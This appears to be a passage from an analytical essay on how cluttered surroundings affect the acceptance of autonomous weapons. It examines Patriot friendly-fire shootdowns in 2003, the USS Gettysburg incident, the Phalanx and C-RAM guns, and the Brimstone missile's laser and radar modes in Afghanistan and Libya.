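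On 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had misidentified his aircraft as an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. In his last email home, White had named American Patriots as one of his main worries (UPI, 2003).

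Almost no civilians were flying over Iraq, and Iraq put hardly any aircraft in the air, so the clutter was the coalition's own aircraft. An attack on a friendly aircraft is a false attack, as is an attack on an airliner. Rules protecting civilians do not forbid attacks on friendly aircraft, but every commander wants to prevent them.

The force controlled the sky, so any aircraft in it was almost certain to be friendly. But the batteries classified the jets they shot down as missiles, and the grounding of Iraq's air force did not obviously rule out a missile. It should have cast more doubt on the Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile, because aircraft usually launch those. With almost no Iraqi aircraft flying, genuine anti-radiation missiles must have been extremely rare, and nearly everything that matched their target profile would have been something else.

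The Board identified several faults behind the two losses. Mode IV, the coded military form of IFF, performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already exposed this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Data links between air-defence systems were also weak. The Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes could not reliably share what they detected or consistently match radar tracks to aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that a failure of the Tornado's own IFF had contributed to its loss.

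The roles were reversed in a third incident, when an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### 41,000 sorties and nine missiles

In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), and the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Board put the ratio of sorties to missiles at 4,000 to 1, though these figures give about 4,600 to 1. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds six Iraqi missiles that the batteries did not fire at because of where the missiles were going to land. Including them lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to 1, so coalition flights still far outnumbered missiles.

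With so few real targets, even a tiny error rate means that a large share of engagements are mistakes. Assume that the Patriots engage all nine missiles and wrongly engage friendly aircraft at the rates below.

| Friendly sorties wrongly engaged | Expected number in 41,000 sorties | Mistakes as a share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (what happened) | 2 | 18% |
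| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.5% |

A system that held fire on 99.9% of friendly flights would have shot at 41 of them, more than four for every enemy missile. The Patriots' error rate was about 20 times lower. By most standards one error in 20,500 flights is an excellent record, but two of the 11 targets the Patriots engaged were friendly aircraft, and three men died.

Counting shootdowns per sortie makes the equipment look worse than it was, because many aircraft passed within reach of several batteries. The Board estimates that the roughly 60 batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million observations, two shootdowns would be one error per million. With the same accuracy, the same equipment would be expected to shoot down only 0.005 aircraft in a sky with 100 friendly sorties.

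Such a low error rate is also nearly impossible to measure beforehand. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one error that occurs once in 20,500 flights, testers would need about 61,000 flights, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the war. But they could have found the cause. Errors like these cluster on aircraft with a faulty transponder or a flight path that resembles a missile's, whereas the calculation assumes they occur at random. Exercises had already shown that the transponders were unreliable.

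### Why the batteries ran largely automatically

The Board described the Patriots' operating protocol as "largely automatic", with crews trained to trust the software. In certain modes a Patriot can fire by itself at something it has classified as hostile, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Board's public summary does not state which mode each battery was in when it fired. These losses are therefore good evidence about automatic classification in clutter, but weaker evidence about weapons that fire without a human decision.

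SpaceNews summarised the Board's finding as too much autonomy, but the human role differed between the two cases. Caplin said the battery that hit the Tornado was following its self-defence rules. For the F/A-18, NBC News reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, and Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, also blamed operators at two batteries. More human control might have saved the Tornado, but it would have helped the F/A-18 only if the operators had followed procedures.

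The Board said that a heavy missile attack would require this kind of automation, because crews could not deal with many fast missiles one at a time. The Army's protocol suited such an attack, but none came, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The Board called the protocol a poor match for those conditions.

The US Army used a largely automatic protocol in one of the most crowded military skies of recent decades, which fits poorly with the view that militaries accept automation only where clutter is low. Speed explains the choice better, since a crew has little time to respond to a ballistic missile. It is also possible that nobody made a choice and the Army kept settings meant for a different war, in which case this is weak evidence of what the Army found acceptable.

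The Board's recommendation fits the clutter explanation better. It called for more operator oversight and control, and gave the complexity of the surroundings as a reason. But it also expected future wars to be harder, with Patriots fighting aircraft and missiles at the same time. Operators would then need to check the system's decisions in conditions that left them no time to do so.

### A cruiser and its own carrier's jets

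On 22 December 2024, 36 years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which also used Aegis, shot down an F/A-18F that was returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The *Gettysburg* also fired at a second F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the pilot accelerated and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the two launches came within about a minute of each other.

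The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, were attacking the carrier's strike group only hours after its first raid on them. According to the Navy's summary, quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and more drones were reported in the air. Counting the two jets, two of these six targets were friendly. That is a higher proportion than the Patriots' two in 11, though six is a very small sample.

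Crew members on the *Gettysburg* mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The mistake was probably easier to make because an aircraft about to land on a carrier flies low towards the ship, as an anti-ship missile does. If so, this ambiguity arises every time a carrier recovers its aircraft, even when the surrounding sea is empty.

The ship had several ways to tell the jets from missiles, and most of them were failing. Its IFF system had broken down repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours. The ship had restricted its main radar until shortly before the launches so that its helicopter could land. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Some calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored.

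Several of these faults had little to do with how many aircraft were in the sky, but clutter made them dangerous. Broken IFF does no harm if every approaching object is an enemy missile, but it can get friendly jets shot down when they are among those objects.

The U.S. Navy's investigators gave most weight to human and organisational failings. Janes quotes their finding that the *Gettysburg* had trained too little with the strike group, that its crew had not challenged one another forcefully enough, and that the group lacked cohesion. The cruiser directed the group's air defence, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the raid on Yemen. The officers responsible for telling friend from enemy therefore had little chance to learn what the carrier's aircraft normally did.

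The investigators called the *Gettysburg* captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", although they accepted that some of its causes were beyond his control. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the Navy had reached the opposite verdict about Captain Rogers, who also fired on false information during an attack. The verdicts may differ partly because the *Gettysburg* was shooting at aircraft from its own carrier, and other people in the group knew they were returning. Rogers had no comparable source of information about Flight 655, only a printed timetable that was 27 minutes out.

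The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident, according to TWZ. Better software should lower the rate of mistakes per aircraft, but it will not change how many friendly aircraft fly around a carrier.

### What "open airspace" meant and how long it lasted

An air-defence commander could call any of these skies open, but in a different sense each time.

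| | What "open" meant | Who had judged it clear | What made that judgement out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian Gulf, 1988 | Anyone could fly there | Nobody | A take-off four minutes after the ship opened fire |
| Iraq, 2003 | The enemy had almost no aircraft flying | Coalition commanders, as regards enemy aircraft | More than one new sortie every two minutes, and any transponder failure |
| Red Sea, 2024 | The strike group controlled its own flights | Nobody for the whole group; the carrier knew its jets were returning | An attack that arrived while the jets were coming in to land |

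The airspace over the Gulf was open to airliners and busy with them. Airlines had the right to use the routes, and no American officer could have ordered them to leave. Iran even argued in its pleading to the International Court of Justice that Flight 655 was in Iranian airspace. The Navy had published a notice in 1987 telling aircraft to listen for its warnings, but few airlines changed their routes. Like the notice that never reached the *Jagvivek*, the warning passed some of the responsibility to people who might not hear it.

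If a commander had certified the sky clear of airliners when the *Vincennes* opened fire on the boats, he might have been right. But Flight 655 took off four minutes later, and within 12 minutes of the first shot it was falling into the sea. The timetable was no more reliable. The fleet had received it only five days earlier, and an officer who used it to work out when the airliner would be gone would have been wrong that morning.

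In Iraq, coalition commanders correctly judged that Iraq's aircraft were not a threat, which is presumably why the Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft. They also kept their own flights to planned routes, which UPI called "airborne highways". But there were 41,000 sorties in 30 days, nearly one a minute. A battery with poor links to the rest of the force could not keep track of that many flights, so it depended on each aircraft to identify itself when it came into view.

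The *Gettysburg*'s crew had the least excuse for not knowing what was in the air, because the aircraft belonged to their own group. The carrier's crew expected the jets back, and the first had refuelled the second shortly before, but this information did not reach the people about to fire in a form they could use. Clearing an area is of little help to a weapon system if the information that it is clear does not reach that system.

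Crews in all three places also treated silence as a sign of an enemy. Flight 655 did not answer the radio, the Tornado's transponder had failed, and the *Gettysburg* could not receive proper replies from its own jets. A target profile that includes "does not identify itself" fits an enemy missile, but also a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or an airliner tuned to another frequency. The number of such aircraft can rise even when no new ones enter the area. When the *Gettysburg*'s equipment failed, every friendly jet nearby became ambiguous at once, and the sailors on watch did not know that anything had changed.

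## The Phalanx gun at sea and on land

Crews in the Gulf, Iraq and the Red Sea all had trouble with IFF signals from aircraft. The Phalanx gun uses radar tracks instead of these signals. The tracks show an object's position, speed and heading. The US Navy has had the gun at sea since 1980, and in 2005 the US Army began using it to protect bases in Iraq. Few other autonomous weapons have moved from open water to the edge of a city, so the changes the Army made are good evidence about the effect of clutter.

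### How the gun finds and hits a missile

The Phalanx has two radars. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the first detects an approaching object at about 10 nautical miles, and the software begins to track it. The second radar locks on at about five miles, and the gun opens fire at about two. A missile flying at 600 knots covers the 10 miles in a minute and is 12 seconds from the ship when the gun starts firing. The U.S. Navy says it automated such guns because the response has to be faster than human reactions.

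The software applies three tests to each track:

1. Is the object getting closer? The software discards anything that is moving away.
2. Could the object hit the ship, given its heading and speed?
3. Is its speed between a set minimum and maximum? The operator can change these limits.

An object matches the target profile if it passes all three, and in automatic mode the gun then attacks it without further human action. The system can handle up to six threats at a time, in order of priority.

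The gun corrects its aim while firing. Its tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing rounds, and the computer turns the gun to close the gap between them. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres, and a round needs at least 1.3 seconds to travel that far, so about 100 rounds are in the air before the first one arrives. The gun stops firing when the missile disappears from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up.

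### Why few civilian objects match the profile

Merchant ships are far too slow to resemble a missile. Most airliners are not flying towards a warship, and those that are will usually be too high. Iran Air Flight 655 might have passed all three tests as it approached the *Vincennes*, but its height alone put it at more than twice the gun's effective range.

The short range therefore protects civilians as much as the profile does. A circle with a 1.5-kilometre radius covers about seven square kilometres, compared with 50 in the examples for search munitions and thousands for an anti-ship missile with an old targeting report. Few civilian pilots or captains have reason to come that close to a warship.

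The designers did allow for some clutter, however. NavWeaps reports that in 1977 trials the gun picked out small, missile-like targets against a background of nearby islands, despite heavy radar jamming.

Friendly aircraft are less well protected, because a jet flying fast and low towards the ship could pass all three tests. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, say that IFF equipment is uncommon on guns of this type. Mechanical and software stops prevent the Phalanx from shooting into its own ship, but not into a ship next to it.

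In 1999 the Navy introduced a version that can also attack small fast boats, helicopters and drones, which are much easier than missiles to confuse with civilian craft. According to the manufacturer's page, RTX's *Last line of defense*, the new version has a camera system, and its control stations let operators identify targets by eye before the gun engages them. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* uses "automatically" for attacks on missiles and fast aircraft, and separately describes attacks on boats, helicopters and drones as something the camera made possible. It looks as though the Navy gave people a larger role once the targets became more ambiguous, before the gun was used on land.

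### Rounds in the battleship *Missouri*

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* was shelling Iraqi positions when it fired chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS *Jarrett* was two or three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a burst at the chaff. GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a US Defense Department account, cites an estimate by the *Missouri*'s former executive officer that four rounds hit the battleship. Three bounced off. The fourth went through thin metal and crossed a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

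Accounts differ on whether a missile was in the air at the time. GulfLINK and NavWeaps place the burst during an Iraqi missile attack, which the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* defeated. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two alarms. The first was for a real missile before dawn, and the *Jarrett* did not fire because the missile was out of its reach. The second came in the afternoon, after the *Gloucester* had left, when another British ship saw smoke on shore and warned of a missile that did not exist. TWZ's account is probably more reliable, because it gives a detailed timeline, whereas GulfLINK was investigating exposure to depleted uranium and covered the sequence of events only briefly. If TWZ is right, the gun's only possible target that afternoon was a decoy from the ship it hit.

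GulfLINK says the gun malfunctioned but does not explain how. Chaff drifts on the wind, so it should have been too slow to pass the gun's speed test. Whatever the cause, this was a false attack on an ambiguous object that came from the gun's own side.

The damage to the *Missouri* was a separate problem, because the battleship was in the path of rounds meant for something else and the gun never mistook it for a missile. Those rounds can travel about 5.5 kilometres, nearly four times the gun's effective range. Stray rounds can therefore land anywhere in an area of about 95 square kilometres, although the Phalanx can hit targets effectively over only about seven.

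### The aircraft that the *Yugiri* shot down

On 4 June 1996, an American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a practice target for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the sky was clear. The *Yugiri*'s Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from the *Yugiri* rescued them.

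A Japanese navy official at first suggested a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that the Japanese inquiry instead blamed the gunnery officer for giving the order to fire before confirming where the aircraft was, and the captain for failing to notice the mistake. According to NavWeaps, the gun was under manual control, so it did not choose the wrong target by itself.

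An aircraft and the target it tows fly the same course at the same speed, so both can pass the gun's tests. The crew has to hold fire until the aircraft is out of danger, then shoot while the target is still approaching. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long. At 340 knots, the target would have been about 25 seconds behind the aircraft on the longer cable and little more than half a second behind on the shorter one. The inquiry's conclusion that the officer fired too early makes more sense with the longer cable, since the shorter one would have left hardly any safe moment to fire.

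This happened in good weather in an almost empty part of the Pacific, and a person gave the order. The only ambiguous object nearby was there because the exercise required it.

Keeping the gun switched off also carries risk. When Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, its Phalanx was on standby and did not fire.

### From ships to bases in Iraq

In 2004, American forces in Iraq asked for a defence against the rockets and mortar bombs landing on their bases. The Army mounted the Phalanx on a flatbed trailer with a generator and connected it to separate radars, warning systems and a command computer. It called the system C-RAM, for "counter-rocket, artillery and mortar". The first units reached Iraq in the summer of 2005. By 2008 there were more than 30 in the region, according to NavWeaps, and British forces had the system around Basra. The gun later defended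 bases in Afghanistan and the area around the US embassy in Baghdad.

Very little in civilian life looks like a mortar bomb on radar, because the bomb is small and fast and follows a curve that a computer can extend to the point where it will land. A C-RAM gun in Baghdad might therefore have less trouble with ambiguous objects than a ship's gun with friendly jets around it. But the city adds another kind of clutter, since millions of people live under the line of fire and helicopters and airliners fly through it.

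| | On a ship | On land, as C-RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Missiles and aircraft; boats, helicopters and drones since 1999 | Rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs |
| Ammunition | Solid armour-piercing rounds | Explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air |
| Limits on where it fires | Stops that protect the ship's own structure | Zones calculated from the flight paths of aircraft |
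| Information about friendly aircraft | No electronic identification on the gun | Constant updates from the command computer |
| Human role | Switches the gun to automatic and can stop it | Activates, supervises and can stop it; may also approve each engagement |

### Ammunition that does not come down whole

At sea, a solid round that misses its target falls into the water. In a district with 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, about 475,000 people would be within the 95 square kilometres that stray rounds can reach. On land the Army therefore uses explosive rounds that self-destruct when their tracer burns out, according to NavWeaps and Military Periscope.

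NavWeaps says the purpose of this ammunition is to keep live rounds from landing on friendly areas and personnel. Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who presented C-RAM at an ICRC expert meeting in 2016, mentioned the risk to "civilians or others". Even an army indifferent to the people of Baghdad would have wanted this ammunition, because many rounds would fall on or near the base that the gun was protecting. Clutter clearly drove the change, but it included the Army's own soldiers as well as civilians.

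Self-destruction also reduces a danger that the explosive creates. A solid round that misses falls as a piece of metal, but an explosive round that lands intact can go off when it hits the ground or when someone picks it up. Some rounds will fail to self-destruct. If one in 100 failed (an invented rate), a four-second burst of 300 rounds at the higher rate of fire would let three live rounds reach the ground. The rounds that do self-destruct still scatter fragments.

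### Zones drawn around aircraft

Hall also explained that, to avoid civilian and friendly aircraft, C-RAM's command computer constantly receives information about their flight paths and uses it to calculate "engagement zones" within which the gun may attack once a commander has activated it. In effect, the software continually renews the certification of a small area of sky. This is a great improvement on the printed timetable aboard the *Vincennes*, though a helicopter missing from the data would be no safer than Flight 655 was.

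Hall described the zones as depending on where aircraft are and did not mention houses, so aircraft safety is the best explanation for this change. Aircraft are also a form of clutter, but the zones would look the same over a city and over an uninhabited desert with the same air traffic. The Army had a recent reason to worry about friendly aircraft, because Patriot batteries had shot down two coalition jets in Iraq the year before it asked for C-RAM.

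The move to land may not have been the cause. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe such updates as general practice for air-defence systems, and missile batteries also often have friend-or-foe equipment. The land-based gun may have gained this information when the Army connected it to a network, which the gun needed anyway to detect small mortar bombs in time. The U.S. Army's *Dragonslayer Battalion Tests New Way to Deploy LPWS* describes the gun as working with a complex network of radars and sensors.

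Boulanin and Verbruggen give stronger evidence for clutter when they compare targets. The land version attacks only projectiles in the air, while the ship's version can also attack surface craft. They say this difference "seems primarily related" to the higher risk on land of collateral damage and of hitting the wrong target. This is plausible, since a gun that fired at vehicles outside a base would be shooting along streets at targets that look like civilian cars. But it is their inference, and another possible explanation is that the Army had asked for protection from rockets and mortars and had other weapons to use against vehicles.

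### The human decision to fire

Hall told the ICRC meeting that the commander retains the decision to attack. But he described a commander who decides when to activate the system, watches it and can switch it off, which is supervised mode. A ship's captain has much the same control over a Phalanx at sea.

*Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (Brabenec, 2009) describes tighter human control during a training course in Oklahoma. A soldier watched the airspace on a radar monitor, and the gun's operators waited for his approval to engage. If units in Iraq did the same, a person approved each engagement, and the gun was not working as an autonomous weapon during those engagements. However, crews under fire may not have followed the procedure taught in the course.

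In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that researchers generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. He also suggested the American presentations on C-RAM as a possible model for how governments explain their weapons. Yet when participants at the ICRC meeting asked whether the speed of such systems left enough time for a human to intervene, they were told that C-RAM operated for limited periods. That reduces the number of things the gun can encounter, but it does not give the operator more time to stop a particular burst.

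If crews on land did approve each engagement, aircraft over the base are a better explanation than a slower threat, and Brabenec's soldier was watching the airspace. A slower threat is unlikely to be the whole reason, because a mortar bomb is typically in the air for less than a minute, roughly as long as a missile takes to cover the last ten miles to a ship. The need for approval could also come from the network, because a person who sees data from several radars can add something that a sailor beside a single gun cannot.

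Liability may also have played a part. An army that drops shells on a friendly city may have to pay compensation and can lose its host's permission to stay. Hall said lawyers periodically reviewed the system, even though US policy exempts defensive weapons of this kind from the special approval it requires for some other autonomous weapons. But lawyers review other weapons too, and neither Hall nor NavWeaps gives liability as a reason for any of the changes.

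The Army used automatic fire on land as well, with computers still detecting, tracking and aiming at the targets, which is not what one would expect if acceptance depended on empty surroundings. It chose a target that little else resembles, limited where the gun could fire, and redesigned the ammunition to reduce the danger to people below. This supports the view that clutter changes the conditions on which militaries accept autonomy more than the view that clutter rules it out. The comparison is imperfect because the threat and the surrounding equipment also differed between sea and land.

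### What falls on people

Few cases of harm are on record. By 2008 the manufacturer had counted 105 defeated attacks, and in 2016 Hall spoke of hundreds. At the same ICRC meeting a speaker, presumably Hall, said that nobody had reported a case of collateral damage in 11 years.

That is a good record if it is complete. But fragments that fell on a roof in wartime Baghdad may have gone unreported, and residents could not easily have told whether they came from the gun or the rocket. The number of engagements also limits what the record can prove. If there were 300, and each had a 1% chance of harming somebody, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did.

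Better ammunition also does not remove the danger from the target's debris. In July 2026 a US service member died and another was wounded in northern Iraq during a controlled detonation of unexploded ordnance from a downed Iranian drone, according to Xinhua's *4 drones shot down near U.S. consulate in Iraq's Erbil* (2026). Xinhua does not identify the weapon that brought the drone down. Any gun or missile that stops a drone without setting off its warhead can leave the same danger on the ground, whether in a street or on a base. One has to weigh this danger against the harm the drone would have done if it had got through.

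### Drones near towns

The land-based Phalanx is still in use. *Phalanx Weapon System Conducts Pre-Action Calibration Firing Exercise at Al-Tanf Garrison* (Brown, 2025) shows one firing in Syria in February 2025. In Iraq, American diplomatic sites are under attack from drones as well as rockets. According to Iraqi security sources cited in Reuters' *Drone intercepted near Baghdad’s Green Zone, military statement says* (2026), the US embassy's air defences shot down two drones near the Green Zone, Baghdad's government district, on 27 October 2026, and debris came down in two places. Reuters does not say whether a Phalanx fired.

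One of the main reasons the gun could work over a city is that mortar bombs have distinctive tracks. Many attack drones have much less distinctive tracks, because they fly at about the speed of a light aircraft and can turn. For the gun to attack them automatically, an operator might have to lower the minimum speed in the target profile, and helicopters, small aeroplanes and friendly drones could then match the profile. RTX says the infrared sensor helps crews on land to identify and confirm incoming threats, which again relies on a person looking at a picture.

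The authorities can also clear the sky temporarily by suspending flights. The airport in Erbil, in northern Iraq, did this on 21 July 2026 because of a wave of drone attacks, and reopened shortly afterwards. That evening, when the airport was apparently open again, the defences at the US consulate in the city shot down four drones.

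## The Brimstone missile with and without a laser on the target

When the US Army moved the Phalanx to land, it kept automatic fire but changed the ammunition and limited where the gun could shoot. For the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) instead added a laser seeker to the Brimstone, an anti-tank missile, so that a person could mark each target. In Libya in 2011, the RAF fired about two dozen missiles from the same family at armoured vehicles near a desert town, and these missiles found their targets by radar alone. The RAF's use of both methods comes close to a direct test of the effect of clutter, although the targets changed along with the surroundings.

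### How the missile searches

Brimstone weighs about 50 kg, and one jet can carry a dozen. The original version has two modes. In direct mode, the crew selects a target through the aircraft's sights before launch. In indirect mode, the crew does not need to see a target, and the missile is an autonomous weapon.

Think Defence, a British defence reference site, explains how the indirect mode works. Before launch, the crew enters the coordinates of the search area, the points where the missile should start and stop searching, and the distance at which it should destroy itself. The missile flies to the area on autopilot. The crew can set a late starting point so that it passes over friendly troops without attacking their vehicles. Once it starts searching, its software compares the radar image of the ground with a library of target types. The radar's wavelength is only about three millimetres,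 which gives enough detail to tell a tank from a lorry, a building or a tree. CSIS calls the area in which the missile may attack a "kill box".

Crews can release missiles in quick succession. To spread them over several vehicles, the software varies each missile's choice of target according to its position, its number and the order of release. An attack on an area uses between three and 12 missiles.

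The search is brief. Published ranges vary, but a common figure for the original missile is 8 km, a distance it covers in well under half a minute near its top speed of Mach 1.8. A commander who judges the area clear therefore has to predict much less than a navy that leaves a mine in the sea for months.

### A battlefield full of tanks

In the early 1980s, the RAF wanted a replacement for its anti-tank cluster bomb. It expected Soviet and allied tanks to attack western Europe in far greater numbers than NATO could match. According to Think Defence, RAF analysts thought the war would end in NATO's surrender or the use of nuclear weapons before anyone could train more aircrew, so the existing crews would have to survive repeated missions. A missile that searched for targets by itself would let them turn away before coming within range of air defences. When the Ministry of Defence reissued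 the requirement in 1992, it called for a completely autonomous weapon. Brimstone entered service in March 2005.

According to Lake, in *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success*, the missile's designers had in mind Soviet tanks on the North German plain. The plain contains Hamburg, Hanover and Bremen, and an invasion would probably have filled its roads with refugees. The expected battlefield would therefore have had many civilians as well as a great many targets. It would also have had a front line, so crews could fire in the general direction of the enemy, as UST Media puts it.

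British planners therefore seem to have been willing to let a missile choose its own targets in a populated country. This is evidence against the view that only empty surroundings made such weapons acceptable, but it is fairly weak because the plan was for a war of survival that never happened.

Tests before the missile became fully operational did not establish how well it would search for targets among other traffic. In California in October 2005, 30 of 31 missiles hit their targets, which included tanks and armoured personnel carriers, but the aircrews had designated those targets with their sights or a targeting camera.

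### Why the RAF added a laser

FlightGlobal (2008) reported that Brimstone had been a challenge for military planners since it entered service because it relied on radar and nobody guided it after launch. In June 2008 the head of the RAF, Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy, confirmed that the missile would get a new seeker. He said this would make it more capable against "the targets we're up against at the moment". The Ministry of Defence said the aim was to make existing weapons more suitable for their environment.

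The rules of engagement in these wars required a person to watch the attack until impact, according to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*. The article gives the example of a school bus full of children, which looks much the same on the radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents.

That example is consistent with the claim that the radar can tell a tank from a lorry. If the RAF had kept a target profile of tanks, the missile would have found few ambiguous objects in Afghanistan, but also almost nothing to attack, because the insurgents fought on foot or from ordinary vehicles. To make the radar mode useful, the RAF would have had to add pickup trucks to the profile, and much of the country's civilian traffic would then have matched it.

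The aircrew or a soldier on the ground marks the target with a laser, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. Crews using this "dual-mode" version can select laser alone, radar alone or both. The RAF requested it in 2007 as an urgent purchase. According to CSIS, the RAF flew the missile over Iraq in December 2008 and first fired it in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009.

When Brimstone uses laser and radar together, the radar still guides part of the flight. In a 2013 test of a later version, the missile used the laser to acquire a vehicle moving at 70 mph, then switched to radar for the final approach. A person chose the vehicle but did not guide the missile all the way. *Brimstone datasheet* (2025), from the manufacturer MBDA, recommends this combination for fast-moving targets in "cluttered environments". MBDA may mean a confusing radar background rather than civilians, but its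 earlier brochure, *Brimstone* (2018), also offers an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

### Two dozen missiles near Sebha

On 15 September 2011, during NATO's air campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya, RAF Tornado jets flew to Sebha, a town in the southern desert where NATO had found a large concentration of armoured vehicles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011), the jets fired "some two-dozen" Brimstone missiles, and radar guided each one to a separate target. In earlier combat in Libya and Afghanistan, crews had fired Brimstones one at a time and guided them by laser.

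Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Lake says two Tornados fired 24: six from the first aircraft, 12 from the second, then six more from the first. Think Defence quotes an account of 22, including the salvo of 12. Both describe this as the first combat use of the original radar-guided missile. CSIS lists Iraq and Afghanistan among the places where the RAF had used it, which is probably imprecise wording.

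It is less clear what the missiles hit. The Ministry of Defence said observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire and that the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged more. That is at most one burning vehicle for every three missiles. Yet CSIS reports a hit rate of over 98% for Brimstone in Libya. If the other 16 missiles at Sebha had missed, the RAF would have had to fire at least 800 in the campaign to reach 98%, but Defense Media Network puts the total at a little over 120.

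The figures may differ because some missiles hit vehicles that did not burn, or hit the same vehicle twice. The 98% may also cover only laser-guided shots, or count every missile that worked as designed. Air Chief Marshal Sir Stephen Dalton, who had succeeded Torpy, told Parliament that Brimstone "did exactly what we expected", which would also be true of a missile that found no target and destroyed itself.

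Sebha is in the desert, but neither the Ministry nor Lake describes the ground around the vehicles or says it was free of civilians, so the evidence does not establish the usual description of an attack in open desert. The Tornados went there because of reports that Gaddafi's troops were shelling the local population, so civilians were probably within artillery range. CSIS records no reported collateral damage, though few independent observers could have reported any.

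NATO did have a procedure for checking the surroundings. Ritchie, in *UK Air Power in Operation Unified Protector, Libya 2011*, an official RAF history, says that nearly all strikes needed clearance from the air operations centre in Italy, where staff had to identify the target positively, apply the rules of engagement and estimate the collateral damage. When a target appeared at short notice, the British air commander could approve an attack almost immediately if the risk of collateral damage was zero or very low, according to *The British Experience*, a chapter in a 2015 study of the war by RAND, an American research organisation.

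If the RAF followed this procedure at Sebha, an identifiable person certified the surroundings before the missiles selected their targets, but may have done so on little evidence. Ritchie says that commanders in Libya often had far less information than they would have had in Afghanistan and had to improvise to cover targets deep in the south.

### The same missile in three settings

| | Afghanistan from 2009 | Libyan towns and front lines, 2011 | Near Sebha, September 2011 |
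|---|---|---|---|
| Typical targets | Motorcycles, pickups, people | Tanks, artillery and armed pickups, some among buildings | A large group of armoured vehicles |
| Surroundings | Civilians mixed with fighters | Often populated, with rebel forces nearby | Desert region, near a town |
| What selected the target | A person with a laser | A person with a laser | The missile's radar |

The comparison within Libya is more informative than the one with Afghanistan, because the RAF was fighting the same enemy under the same command. In July 2011 a laser-guided Brimstone destroyed a government tank hidden in a narrow alley in a town in the Nafusa highlands, without damaging the buildings around it. A radar search might also have recognised the tank, but it could not have assessed the danger to the people living beside it.

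The clutter near the Libyan front lines included rebel vehicles as well as civilians. Ritchie lists the similarity between the two sides' ground forces among the difficulties of targeting. A target library might identify a Soviet-designed tank correctly without showing whether Gaddafi's troops or the rebels were driving it. Near Sebha, which Gaddafi's forces still held, a tank was much more likely to be theirs. The radar mode suited Sebha partly because there were fewer friendly vehicles to hit.

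### Targets, stocks and rules

The Ministry gave a different reason for the salvo, which was that NATO had found so many armoured vehicles in one place. A salvo is the obvious choice against a large group, because marking each vehicle in turn gives the others time to scatter, but there is no reason to fire a dozen missiles at a single tank in a town.

A shortage of armoured targets explains much of the missile's history in Afghanistan but not in Libya, where coalition aircraft had destroyed 176 tanks and 108 other armoured vehicles by mid-April 2011. The RAF did not fire a radar-guided salvo there until September, at Sebha. Gaddafi's forces may have been too dispersed for one earlier, although on 12 April British jets used laser-guided bombs and Brimstones to destroy eight tanks just outside Misrata, about as many vehicles as observers saw burning at Sebha.

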